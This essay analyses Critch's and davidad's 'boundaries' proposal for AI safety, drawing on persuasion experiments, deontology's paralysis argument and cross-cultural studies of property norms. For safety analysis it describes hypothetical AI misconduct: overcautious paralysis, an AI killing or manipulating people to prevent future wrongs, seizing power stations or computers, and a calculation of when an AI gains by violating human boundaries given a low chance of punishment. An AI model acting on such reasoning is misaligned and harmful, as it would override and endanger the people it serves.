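Persuasion reaches people through their normal senses, which is why davidad calls it a weak point of the boundaries concept. He suggests two fixes.

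One proposal is to ban messages from autonomous superhuman systems to humans. Isolated supervisory AIs of roughly human ability would examine each action such a system proposed, and would reject any action in which they could read a message with real content. The other is to adopt a criterion for deception proposed by the writer Mariven. Applying it requires a model of people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad concedes is "certainly not 100% scientifically accurate".

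AI systems can already out-persuade experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters among them chose the issues and had paid time to research them.

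| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the 56 debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

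Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this number predicted persuasion well across humans and AIs. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart.

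Mariven's criterion might catch the false claims, but it would probably permit an AI to overwhelm someone with true claims that all favour one side. Banning communication with superhuman AI would stop both, but would also rule out chatbots that people find useful, if "superhuman" includes systems that only beat experts at persuasion. The experiment suggests a third fix, which is to hold an AI to human speed and length in conversation. A machine could check a limit of, say, 55 words every 90 seconds without any theory of manipulation. However, the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, and it could talk to millions of people at once. The limit would also forbid a 300-word answer to somebody who had asked for one.

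The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, and most of the effect faded, so these results don't show that an AI can take over someone's mind in a quarter of an hour. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. These effects might add up differently in people who talk to the same AI every day.

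### Breath, smoke and small risks

The boundary rule can also forbid too much. Some of the carbon dioxide you breathe out ends up in other people's lungs. They don't perceive your share of it or decide to let it in, so on a strict reading you are violating their boundaries. Soot from a power station gets into the bodies of everyone downwind. An AI that drives a lorry exposes everyone along the road to a small risk of death. If all of these counted as violations, an AI could hardly use electricity without violating the boundaries of millions of people.

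Critch's formula measures the size of a leak, and a stranger's breath would score close to zero. davidad's hypothesis likewise requires only that the scores be near zero, which leaves open how near they must be.

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI that may not take any risk of causing serious harm can't act at all, because virtually every act carries some risk. Designers could instead permit acts whose probability of being safe is above some threshold. But the threshold would be arbitrary, and it wouldn't help the AI choose between two forbidden acts. An AI forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction needs a reason to prefer the thousand deaths. davidad's scores could supply one, since they measure how bad a violation is, but the threshold would still be arbitrary.

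A single threshold also gives strange results. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) describes a button that gives you a modest benefit but might kill one person. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and the probability of a death is just below it. You then learn that the button might kill a million people, with the same probability. That probability is still below the threshold, but the expected number of deaths has risen from about 0.000001 to about 1. The paper concludes that the acceptable probability must depend on how bad the outcome would be.

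It also depends on what one counts as an act. If each lorry delivery has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, it easily passes a limit of one in a million. But if the AI plans a million deliveries, the chance that at least one of them kills someone is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or 9.5%. The same limit permits every delivery and forbids the plan.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen use the button on the way to a more general problem for deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

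1. Almost everything you do slightly changes the timing of what other people do. If you drive to the supermarket, you delay other drivers, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes an egg and therefore who is born.
2. The people who exist because of your drive will harm some people and save others, and so will their descendants. You have no reason to expect more of one than of the other.
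3. If you go out, you do these harms. If you sit still, you only allow whatever harms happen instead.
4. It is worse to do harm than to allow it, and the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons for giving someone an equal benefit.
5. These distant effects are so numerous that they outweigh the ones you can foresee.

It follows that you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and use it as an objection to the usual versions of the fourth premise.

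They illustrate the argument with a pair of magic dice. If you roll them, you get a dollar, and someone either dies or is saved. If the chances are equal and a death counts three times as heavily as a rescue, the expected value of a roll, ignoring the dollar, is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Going to the supermarket is like rolling the dice many times.

davidad's scores make the problem worse. Since they can't go above zero, a rescue counts for nothing, and the value of a roll is negative however many people it might save. Suppose an AI reroutes a city's traffic, and thirty years later a driver who would otherwise never have been born runs over a pedestrian. The car violates the pedestrian's boundary, and it wouldn't have happened without the rerouting. The AI gets no credit for the accidents it happened to prevent, unless the designers let prevented violations cancel out caused ones. That would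 bring back the trading that the limit of zero was meant to stop.

Charlotte Unruh's reply, which D'Alessandro believes is correct, is the most useful one for designers. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), she holds that doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the behaviour doesn't raise anyone's risk beforehand. The rerouting is about as likely to prevent an accident for each pedestrian as to cause one. If someone's risk of being run over is 0.1% with or without the new routes, the AI hasn't wronged them, even if they are later hit. A checker could apply this test because it already works with predicted probabilities.

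MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar idea and rejected it. They imagine a town that wants to buy an ambulance with an AI on board. The AI will run over a pedestrian if necessary to save a larger number of patients inside. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance lowers everyone's risk of dying. MacAskill and Mogensen still think buying it would be wrong. A checker that measures each person's risk only on the day of the purchase will approve the ambulance, but one that measures it again when somebody is standing in the road will make the ambulance stop. Designers who adopt Unruh's principle therefore have to decide when to measure the risk.

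*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* replies that MacAskill and Mogensen never show that harms count for enough more than benefits to support their conclusion. If a typical life contains far more good than bad, an act that changes who is born may be permissible even if harms count for more. This could answer the argument for many deontologists, but not for scores that ignore benefits. A commenter there suggests a narrower idea of causing. Carbon emissions cause floods because they make floods more likely, whereas your mother's schoolteacher didn't cause your birth, even if you wouldn't exist without some chance event in the classroom. An AI responsible only for harms it made more likely could reroute traffic.

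davidad's framework also allows a simpler solution, because his scores cover events only up to a set time. If the model ends after a year, no child conceived because of the rerouting will be old enough to drive. But the AI could then release a poison that kills people after twenty years, so the time limit has to be long enough for slow harms and short enough to avoid paralysis.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to escape the paralysis argument by devoting practically everything we do to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of extinction. They admit this is extremely demanding, and for an AI it would be close to the opposite of a minimal target.

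### When a harmless AI becomes dangerous

Paralysis is annoying in an AI, but it sounds safe. D'Alessandro argues that an AI with strong duties against harm could instead become a threat to humanity. He starts from an argument against having children:

1. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming someone, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting them.
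3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to have children.

Most deontologists believe that their duties apply to their own acts, so an AI that accepted this might refuse to help create people. But many also believe that you should prevent yourself from doing wrong in the future. Suppose the AI expects humans to use it to settle other galaxies and create 10²³ new people. On some versions of deontology, it might then kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now to avoid taking part in a much greater wrong.

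A more scrupulous AI could persuade people to stop having children without breaking its rules. It might need to convince only a small group of leaders who could persuade or force everyone else. It could also buy up the resources that civilization depends on and refuse to sell them at affordable prices. D'Alessandro notes that manipulation is hard to distinguish from very skilful rational persuasion, so an AI might be permitted to use methods we would call manipulative.

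The boundary rule answers the argument about children better than the theories he examines do. It doesn't treat pain as a violation, so the second premise gives no grounds under the rule for objecting to parents, and creating a person doesn't cross a boundary that already existed. For the same reasons, the rule permits an AI to build a mind that suffers from the start. If designers forbid that by treating the creation of suffering as a violation, they have to explain why parents may still have children, all of whom will suffer at some point. They could set a limit on how much suffering is too much, or weigh it against the good in a life, but both require the kind of judgement that the boundary rule was supposed to avoid.

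D'Alessandro also discusses libertarian deontology, the established theory closest to respect for boundaries. It protects self-ownership and forbids others to use or interfere with people without their consent. He thinks it may avoid some of the problems with having children, but he doubts that it offers a simple route to safety, citing monopolists who own all of a vital resource and hobbyists who engineer deadly viruses in their garages. Many libertarians would restrict property rights in some such cases, but he finds it unclear which principle would prevent catastrophes and still leave people with strong rights over themselves. The farmland example is even harder for such a theory, because the resource can become unaffordable without a monopolist.

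### Who decides what is normal

davidad's idea of operating conditions deals with breath quite well. People have always breathed air that others have breathed out, and any sensible model of a human body allows for it. Nerve gas is outside the normal range, so releasing it is a violation.

Davidad's test can miss pollution that has become common, as it misses common viruses and advertising. Leaded petrol was normal for decades and damaged children's brains, but a model fitted to the people of that time would not have registered much of a violation. The test could also count something harmless as a violation. If an AI released a harmless new gas that stayed in everyone's blood, a model of normal bodies would fail to predict it.

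Designers could define the range by what a body can take without damage, rather than by what it is used to. This works for noise below a certain level. But for a pollutant that does a little damage at any dose, the only safe level is zero, so somebody has to decide how much illness is acceptable in return for electricity. Regulators often make such decisions, and an AI could follow their limits as it could follow local property law. It would still need another rule for substances that no regulator has assessed, including any it invents.

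## Why agents of every kind are expected to accept the rule

People who disagree about religion, politics and the good life may still agree to leave one another's bodies, homes and countries alone. Critch thinks this kind of agreement could extend to AI systems and even to civilizations that never meet, and he has argued for this in four ways since 2022. He does not conclude from any of these arguments that every agent would obey such norms, and in 2023 he wrote that he strongly suspected AI systems would not adopt them automatically.

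### A safe place to walk away to

The earliest argument starts from the gap in bargaining theory that led Critch to boundaries, which is that the theory does not fix what each party gets if talks fail. This fallback affects the deal. Suppose Ann and Ben can earn €100 by working together and have to agree on how to split it. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains, where each person's gain is what they get minus what they would have had without a deal. If both get nothing when talks fail, they split the money evenly, because 50 × 50 is larger than 60 × 40 or the product for any other split.

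Now suppose Ann can threaten, at no cost to herself, to do €40 of damage to Ben's house if he refuses her terms. Ben's fallback drops to −40. If Ann gets x, the product is

x × (100 − x + 40)

which is largest when x = 70. The threat earns Ann €20 although she never carries it out. If Ben's house is safe from her, the threat is empty and they go back to an even split.

Several proofs, known as folk theorems, show that players who meet repeatedly or can make commitments may settle into any of a very large range of stable arrangements. They therefore can't work out which one to expect from game theory alone. A boundary helps because both players can see it. For example, Ann can know where Ben's house ends without knowing what he values.

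Critch asks three questions in turn to find out what fallback the parties have. Does a strong physical barrier already surround each party? If not, does a social convention protect them? If neither exists, would they have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance? This phrase, made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, means choosing the rules before you know which position you will occupy. If the parties would have agreed, Critch writes, they "might have already acausally agreed" on a convention, meaning that each could work out the agreement without talking to the other.

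In Ann and Ben's case, the veil argument depends on either spending on defence or a dislike of risk. If neither knows who will be able to make threats, each has an equal chance of getting €70 or €30. The average is €50, the same as they would each get under a rule that protects houses, so someone who cares only about the average has no reason to want the rule unless threats lead to spending on defence. If both pay €10 for guards, the average falls to €40. Someone who prefers a certain €50 to a gamble would want the rule even without the guards.

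Most people are cautious in this way, and fighting usually wastes a lot, so the argument works well for people who might end up on either side. But a powerful AI would already know which side it was on. The agreement it would have made without knowing this would restrain it only if it cared about such hypothetical agreements, and Critch doesn't argue in the post that it would care.

The fallback may also be less fixed than the argument suggests. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment that after talks break down, the parties can start bargaining again while the conflict is under way. For example, two countries that fail to agree on fishing rights may begin seizing each other's boats. They then negotiate over the boats, and each relies on a smaller safe area than before, perhaps only its coast. If those talks fail, the conflict escalates again. On this view, boundaries come in layers, and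 a stronger party can push a weaker one back from one layer to the next. Nesov thought that failed AI alignment would probably end with all of humanity's boundaries ignored.

### What survival proves

Critch also explained, in a comment under his essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), what led him to write his series of posts on boundaries. While working on the mathematics of agents a few years earlier, he had noticed that wherever agents last, there are norms or "tendencies" to respect their boundaries, "almost tautologically".

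It is nearly a tautology because a living system, in his sense, maintains its own boundary. If outsiders constantly broke through a cell's membrane, the cell would die, so the cells we find must have had mostly intact membranes. The same goes for a family whose home is still standing, or a country that has kept its borders for two centuries.

But an intact boundary may only show that its owner is well defended. Imagine two gardens that have kept their flowers for ten years. One has no fence, and the neighbours choose not to walk on it. The other has a high wall and a fierce dog. If you only counted the gardens that survived, you couldn't tell which neighbours respect the flowers and which are afraid of the dog. You would have to see whether the neighbours still keep out after the dog dies.

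Critch put "tendencies" in quotation marks, and the word may be broad enough to include deterrence, as when a burglar avoids a house because it has a dog. If so, his observation is true but offers little reassurance about AI. People's present defences are walls, passwords, police and armies, all built against other people. If a much more capable AI can get past them, past survival gives us no reason to expect that it will hold back, since a species can survive for a long time without any norm protecting it, as dodos did on Mauritius before sailors arrived.

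The observation also covers only how others treat an agent that lasts. Such an agent may still violate the boundaries of others, as lions have lasted by breaking through the skins of antelopes. Selection might even favour agents that do this. In a talk on the long-term future, Carlsmith argues that good values may be unable to compete with "locust-like" ones that maximize growth and power for their own sake, even if people have solved the technical problem of alignment. A civilization with locust-like values could defend its own boundaries very well and take everything outside them.

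Persistence establishes that almost every agent wants its own boundary left alone. An AI that designs bridges needs its memory and computers in working order as much as a farmer needs a healthy body. Agents that share this interest could all gain from a rule of mutual respect, provided each has something to fear from the others.

### Norms for civilizations that never meet

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, suggests that civilizations too far apart to exchange any signal could still come to support some of the same norms, because each could reason about which norms the others would support. He calls this "acausal" because the civilizations have no causal effect on one another. Similarly, two mathematicians who never communicate can both work out that there is no largest prime number, and each can be confident that the other can too.

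Earlier stories about such agreements described trade, usually through simulation. Civilization A simulates civilization B, which is simulating A, so each sees what the other wants. A then makes beautiful paperclips, which B values, and B gives some animals happy lives, which A values. Critch objects that the models have to contain models of each other without end, and that bargaining with one partner at a time is inefficient. He thinks a civilization would do better to ask what distant civilizations in general would want or tolerate, and that moral philosophers have long been doing something like this.

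The first problem seems to affect reasoning as well, since A has to think about B thinking about A. Critch's answer is a short theorem called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "both civilizations keep out of each other's territory", and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose each civilization has adopted the policy of keeping out if it is provable that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. Together the two policies give

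□(□x → x) → x

where the arrow means "if … then". From this x follows in six steps:

1. If x is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it. So x → (□x → x).
2. Step 1 is itself provable, so anyone with a proof of x can extend it into a proof of □x → x. So □x → □(□x → x).
3. The two policies give □(□x → x) → x.
4. Joining steps 2 and 3 gives □x → x.
5. Step 4 now has a proof, so □(□x → x).
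6. By step 3, x is true.

Neither civilization has to run a model of the other, and the reasoning ends after six lines. However, the proof depends on both having adopted the policy in step 3. If B's policy is to take whatever it can, the proof fails and A has no assurance. The lemma also works for any x, so two civilizations could use it to agree on something arbitrary, such as painting their moons green. It therefore explains how distant agents could reach an agreement, but not why the agreement would be about boundaries.

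Critch also expects boundaries to come up because moral beings can't exist or function without them, and he thinks most agents would like the idea of respecting them once they reflected on it. He compares the norm of getting someone's consent before entering their home with the norm of copying each season's fashions. Many people find the second shallower, and he thinks this is because only the first is about a boundary. On a cosmic scale, the first norm would require aliens to get some form of consent from us before visiting Earth. He says only that such norms are "probably pretty normal" among distant civilizations, and he leaves the full argument for another time.

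A reviewer of the post found this plausible but far from clear, partly because Critch had produced few compelling mathematical models of boundaries. The reviewer argued that human moral philosophy probably reflects human circumstances, and that other civilizations may have norms we would never guess. The reviewer also doubted that searching for proofs is a realistic way to reach agreement, because the search is intractable and the known results cover little more than toy examples.

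Other doubts concerned who benefits from the norms. The reviewer thought the post implied that an AI that cares only about paperclips would be fairly nice to humans if it followed the norms, though Critch doesn't state this. The usual reason to be nice is that others will then be nice to you, but a very powerful agent needs this less. It may also regard humans as too primitive to count as "others", or hold our treatment of animals against us.

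Critch doesn't offer the norms as a comprehensive solution to AI safety. People often fail to follow them, and he expects that AI systems could too. But he does expect that thinking about the norms will make people somewhat kinder.

### Giving the same answer as everyone else

Critch makes his most detailed argument in the 2026 essay. It uses an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people can often coordinate without communicating if one option stands out. Such an option is now called a Schelling point.

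Critch explains the idea with three versions of a meeting in Paris. You and a friend have agreed to meet there tomorrow during the day, but haven't set a time or place. In the first version, you have lost your phone, and your friend may not know this. In the second, the phone network and internet are down across the city, and each of you knows that the other knows it. Most people would then go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, more confidently than in the first version, because they know their friend is trying to guess the same answer. In the third version, ten strangers chosen at random from all living people join the game. Critch thinks this makes the Eiffel Tower an even safer guess, since the most common choice in a large group is easier to predict than one person's choice.

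The larger group can also make people more willing to take part. Walking across Paris is a nuisance, and you may stay in your hotel if you doubt that anyone will be at the tower. If you expect most of the others to go, you are more likely to go yourself. They can predict this, which makes them more likely to go too. Critch calls this loop the Schelling participation effect. It starts only if people are already confident enough that others will go, as they are when one landmark is much better known than the rest.

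He then applies the game to moral questions. For a question Q with a fixed set of answers and a population P, the Schelling answer is the one that most members of P would give if they answered separately and all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. When P contains every plausible kind of intelligent civilization, Critch calls this the cosmic Schelling answer. If the cosmic Schelling answer to "Is X good or bad?" is "good", then X is Schelling-good. Critch stresses that calling X Schelling-good is different from calling it good.

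The answer depends on which population is asked. A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of his life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the point from which France measures its road distances. Google's Gemini chose the Eiffel Tower when he asked it in English and Notre-Dame when he asked in French. Critch agreed that comparing answers across populations is important, and said that much of the hard work of moral reasoning is balancing them.

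Near-unanimity in this game may also hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose that 55% of a population think some practice is bad and 45% think it is good, and everyone knows these figures. If they all try to give the most common answer, nearly 100% will answer "bad". The 45% still think the practice is good, but they have correctly predicted what the others will say.

### The argument that stealing is bad

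The essay's main example is stealing, and a commenter suspected that Critch had picked it because humans care about it so much. Critch replied that he had arrived at it from the mathematics. He had noticed that lasting agents have boundaries that others tend to respect, so he looked for ordinary English words for pushing or pulling things through a boundary, and "stealing" was the word for taking something out through someone else's boundary. People didn't see why a norm against stealing should appeal to very different agents, so he wrote an essay on Schelling points to explain why.

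Critch's definition of stealing avoids human concepts such as property law. Stealing means violating the resource boundaries of an agent that can coordinate with others, without that agent's permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Critch excludes stable predation and parasitism because everyone involved can anticipate them. This may exclude too much. If an AI took a tenth of every harvest so regularly that farmers planned for it, their expectations would be stable, and it is unclear whether the AI would be stealing.

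The argument has five parts:

1. It is easy to argue for "stealing is bad". Any being or group that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it put them. Theft upsets those plans, so most civilizations, weighted by population, would probably develop some norm against it.
2. It is hard to argue for "stealing is good". If every part of a civilization had to guard its supplies against every other part, little would be left for anything else. Even a commune that owns everything jointly needs to know who will be using the tractor on Tuesday.
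3. The difference between these two cases is easy to notice. The first needs a sentence or two, while the second needs contrived assumptions or a new meaning of "stealing".
4. Everyone in the game is looking for the answer that others will give. They expect the others to notice the difference too, so "bad" stands out as the Eiffel Tower does.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

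Critch adds that the norm works at every scale, helping people within a village, villages within a country, and perhaps civilizations within some larger group. He expects such norms to support larger populations, which then make up more of the respondents.

One objection is that the definition already contains the conclusion, since almost anyone would call something bad if it violates permission and causes instability. Critch largely accepts this. He wants the first steps to be very simple, because the game works only if everyone can expect everyone else to see them. He is more interested in how the game turns a slight advantage in simplicity into a confident shared answer.

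Relying on simple reasons can also mislead us. In one of Critch's examples, 20% of the population answer "bad" for a simple reason, 10% answer "good" for another simple reason, and 70% answer "good" for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We would see only the simple reasons and guess "bad", although 80% answer "good". Critch admits that he can't rule out a more complex argument that would overturn the verdict on stealing.

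The verdict is also weaker than the rule designers would give an AI, which is a side constraint that forbids theft whatever the reasons for it. "Stealing is bad" means here that theft counts against a plan, all else being equal. It leaves room for a starving person to take bread, and Critch doesn't expect people to agree easily about exceptions such as war and emergencies. An AI could sincerely accept the verdict and still seize a power station because it judged that the benefits were larger.

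In the essay, Critch also asks whether it is good or bad to uphold stable and mutually understood boundaries around resources, and to prefer bargaining and consent to seizure. He answers "good" but gives no detailed argument, partly because he would find it reassuring if people and AI systems could work it out for themselves.

### Whether other minds would think about theft

Wei Dai objected in the comments that stealing might be a prominent moral question only for beings like us. He constantly "kills" and "steals from" his coding agents. When one goes wrong, he stops it and gives its computing resources to another, and the agents do the same to agents under them. He imagined a civilization built this way, with countless agents all serving one superintelligence that had taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers made under threat. Its members might think stealing is good, because asking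 permission wastes time, or might never think about it.

Wei Dai concluded that theft becomes a moral issue only under certain conditions. People have different goals and can't simply make one another share them, so they compete for resources. An individual human also gains only so much from taking things by force, whereas an AI that can create perfectly loyal copies of itself can use any amount of stolen computing power.

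One commenter answered that stopping a coding agent isn't good, but that little is lost, because the model behind the agent still exists and can start again at once, whereas a human worker takes years to train. Critch asked how often Wei Dai actually intervenes. If Wei Dai redirects an agent after almost every word it produces, then the two are better described as one system, and moving resources within one system isn't theft. This reply is reasonable for dealings within the imagined civilization, whose members may have no more boundaries between them than the departments of a firm. But it doesn't cover that civilization's conquest of its planet, which is the case that matters most for AI safety.

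Wei Dai also thought the argument assumed that everyone in the cosmos is trying to agree on the same questions. Critch replied that this is a condition of the thought experiment, not a claim about what real agents do. So even if the superintelligence's subjects had never thought about theft, they could work out that "bad" was the winning answer once someone explained the game to them. This defends the claim about the Schelling answer but makes it less relevant to how such a civilization would behave, since the civilization may never play the game.

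### Stealing from outsiders

Many groups condemn theft among their own members but approve of raiding others. Critch argues that such groups support his case, because they already treat stealing as bad wherever they cooperate and merely limit the norm to a small group. He adds that they could also see that larger groups would need the same norm.

A commenter replied that raiders would find the question unnatural because it combines stealing from your own group with stealing from outsiders. If the two were asked about separately, everyone might agree that the Schelling answer is "bad" for the first and "good" for the second, so whoever words the question would largely decide the answer.

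Critch agreed that one should try splitting questions in different ways, but he rejected this result because two groups also belong to a larger whole, which can prosper from trade between them or be ruined by their raids. He conceded that if the question were whether it is better to steal from outsiders or from your own group, the answer might well be "outsiders". The commenter found the point about scale plausible, but noted that law enforcement gets harder as the scale increases. A village can punish a thief more easily than the world can punish a large country.

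Critch's reply relies on the outsiders having something to offer. *morality as coordination vs altruism* distinguishes harm to your own group, harm to outsiders you might profit from trading with, and harm to powerless people who can't trade or cooperate with you. A tribe that regularly steals its neighbours' sheep may find that buying wool is more profitable, but it has no such reason to stop harming people with nothing to sell. A superintelligent AI might see humanity as having nothing to offer once machines could do everything that people do.

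The verdict may also depend on how we weight the respondents. Critch weights civilizations by population. The commenter suggested that weighting them by the resources they command should give more influence to bacteria and to singletons that have consumed their home planets. Suppose a thousand trading civilizations use one planet each, while a single superintelligence has consumed ten thousand. The traders outvote it a thousand to one if each civilization counts equally, but it outvotes them ten to one if votes are weighted by resources.

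Critch proposes reducing this dependence by starting with any population one considers general, asking each member which population they would consider general, averaging the answers, and repeating. Another commenter feared that the process would end with agents who count only themselves. Selfish agents gradually collect all the influence, because they pass none on while generous agents give some of theirs away. Critch answered that civilizations do better when their members recognize that others exist and are useful. That may be right about how civilizations grow, but the averaging procedure doesn't measure growth.

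### Recognizing a norm and following it

Critch says he knew communities where most people were having premarital sex, even though everyone knew the Schelling answer was that it is bad. If a survey had asked them to match their neighbours' answers, they would have confidently chosen "bad".

He distinguishes between recognizing, endorsing and adhering to a norm. A norm could be the cosmic Schelling answer if 1% of the population followed it and 99% had no norm on the matter, as long as the argument for it was much easier to find than the argument against it. The 2026 essay is therefore mainly about what agents would recognize. If its argument holds, an AI that robs a bank will probably know, much as human bank robbers do, that others regard this as bad.

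A commenter asked why anyone should act on these answers, and suggested that most beings would say you should follow your own sense of morality instead. Critch said that acting on one's own morality, all things considered, sounded reasonable to him. He only wants the shared answers to be among the things considered, and he thinks agents with almost any goal have some reason to include them. Following simple, widely recognized norms makes you predictable, which attracts partners. It also spares you constant hostility with those who would otherwise have cooperated.

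These reasons depend on how much an agent's partners are worth to it. An AI that could gain €10 million by seizing a company's computers, but would then lose €1 million a year in trade for the next twenty years, does better to leave the computers alone. If it could seize everything the company would ever have sold to it, it would lose nothing by ending the trade. One commenter doubted that any cosmic norm stops massively powerful beings from trampling much weaker ones. The commenter thought that norms of coordination obviously make sense only between agents whose power is within a few orders of magnitude, and that something more would have to explain why they should protect grass. Critch thinks they do protect grass, though far less than humans, and warned against treating the grass's small value as zero.

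Another commenter offered a blunter Schelling answer, that exploiting powerless sentient beings is good. Critch disagreed, though he was less confident than he was about stealing. Beings who are strong today might be weak tomorrow, so he expects most of them to want a norm of mercy towards the powerless as insurance. He also thinks it reasonably likely that someone outside our world is observing it, or that a civilization from Earth will one day meet aliens, and that these observers or aliens would judge us by how we treat other sentient life.

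An agent has reason to respect boundaries as insurance against punishment only if it thinks punishment is likely enough. Suppose that an AI must give up 1% of its resources to respect humanity's boundaries, and that it would lose everything if it violated them and a stronger power found out and punished it. The AI does better to respect them if it puts the chance of being caught and punished above 1%. An AI that puts the chance at 0.1% would do better to take what it wants, and so would one that expects the stronger power to be indifferent.

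Designers can train an AI to follow the norms without waiting for it to find these reasons convincing. In a reply under *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch wrote that it is probably easier to align an AI with norms like these than with arbitrary ones, "for better or for worse". He thought the claim probably deserved its own essay.

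## What cross-cultural studies show about agreement

In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Lakin suggests that people may be able to agree on a minimal membrane for each being they care about. The main cross-cultural studies of morality and personal space were designed to answer other questions, such as whether morality is a form of cooperation or how close people like to stand to a stranger. Their results can show that norms resembling the boundary rule are common, but not that people would accept the rule itself or want an AI to follow it.

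### Property in 60 societies

The best evidence concerns property. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested a theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping your group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's possessions.

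The researchers used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of the societies they have studied). They took 60 societies from a sample meant to represent all regions of the world. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and a trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality and read each one to see whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 relevant paragraphs. For property, this coder's first answers agreed fairly well with the researchers' (0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the three settled the remaining differences by discussion.

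"Is It Good to Cooperate?" reports 962 moral judgements of seven cooperative behaviours across 60 societies, of which 961 were favourable. Respect for property accounted for 219 of the judgements, including the one unfavourable one, and appeared in 54 societies, more than any of the other six behaviours.

The coders' category of property is close to what Critch calls a boundary. It included territory, trespass, damage, use without permission, people's homes and personal space. But one favourable paragraph was enough to count a society, so a society could be among the 54 because its members condemned cattle theft, even if no ethnographer had written about homes or trespass. The coders also accepted a norm against stealing "from your group at least", so the number doesn't show how many societies protect outsiders, which is what the objection about raiders is about.

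The other six societies didn't disapprove of respecting property. The coders simply found nothing about it, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven norms. Some dissenting societies may still exist outside the sample. If 5% of all societies disapproved of respecting property, the chance that 54 randomly chosen ones would include none of them is

0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.06

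or 6%. The study is therefore good evidence that such societies are rare, but not that there are none.

The coders recorded only whether the norm was present, so the evidence is weaker on how much it matters to people. One ethnographer called respect for property "the keystone of all interpersonal relations" among the Tarahumara of Mexico, but a society that regarded theft as a minor fault would have counted the same. There is some evidence about seriousness from an earlier survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which Curry and colleagues list in their supplement. It found general agreement on how serious various offences were and how severely the state should punish them.

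### Counting words in 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer because reading thousands of paragraphs by hand is slow. They made lists of words for each of the seven kinds of behaviour. The lists for property include "ownership", "birthright" and "prior claim", along with "bandit", "defraud" and "carjack". The computer then calculated the share of words from each list in every paragraph labelled "Ethics" in the archive, a total of 9,653 paragraphs and about 1.6 million words from 256 societies. They used the 60 societies that people had already coded to turn these shares into predictions.

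| Norm | Found by hand in 60 societies | Predicted for the same 60 | Predicted for 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping the group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Returning favours | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (with generosity in the predictions) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

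Across all 256 societies, the prediction for property is 78%. The method makes many mistakes with individual paragraphs. For family norms, it correctly picked out 110 paragraphs and wrongly picked out 469. For property, its agreement with the hand coding was only 0.23 on the same scale from 0 to 1. These errors inflated most of the predictions, most obviously the one for fair division, but not the one for property. Alfano and colleagues reasoned that the errors are about the same in all societies, so the norms are probably about as common in the other 196 as in the original 60. This is plausible, but it means that the larger study extends the smaller one and doesn't independently support it.

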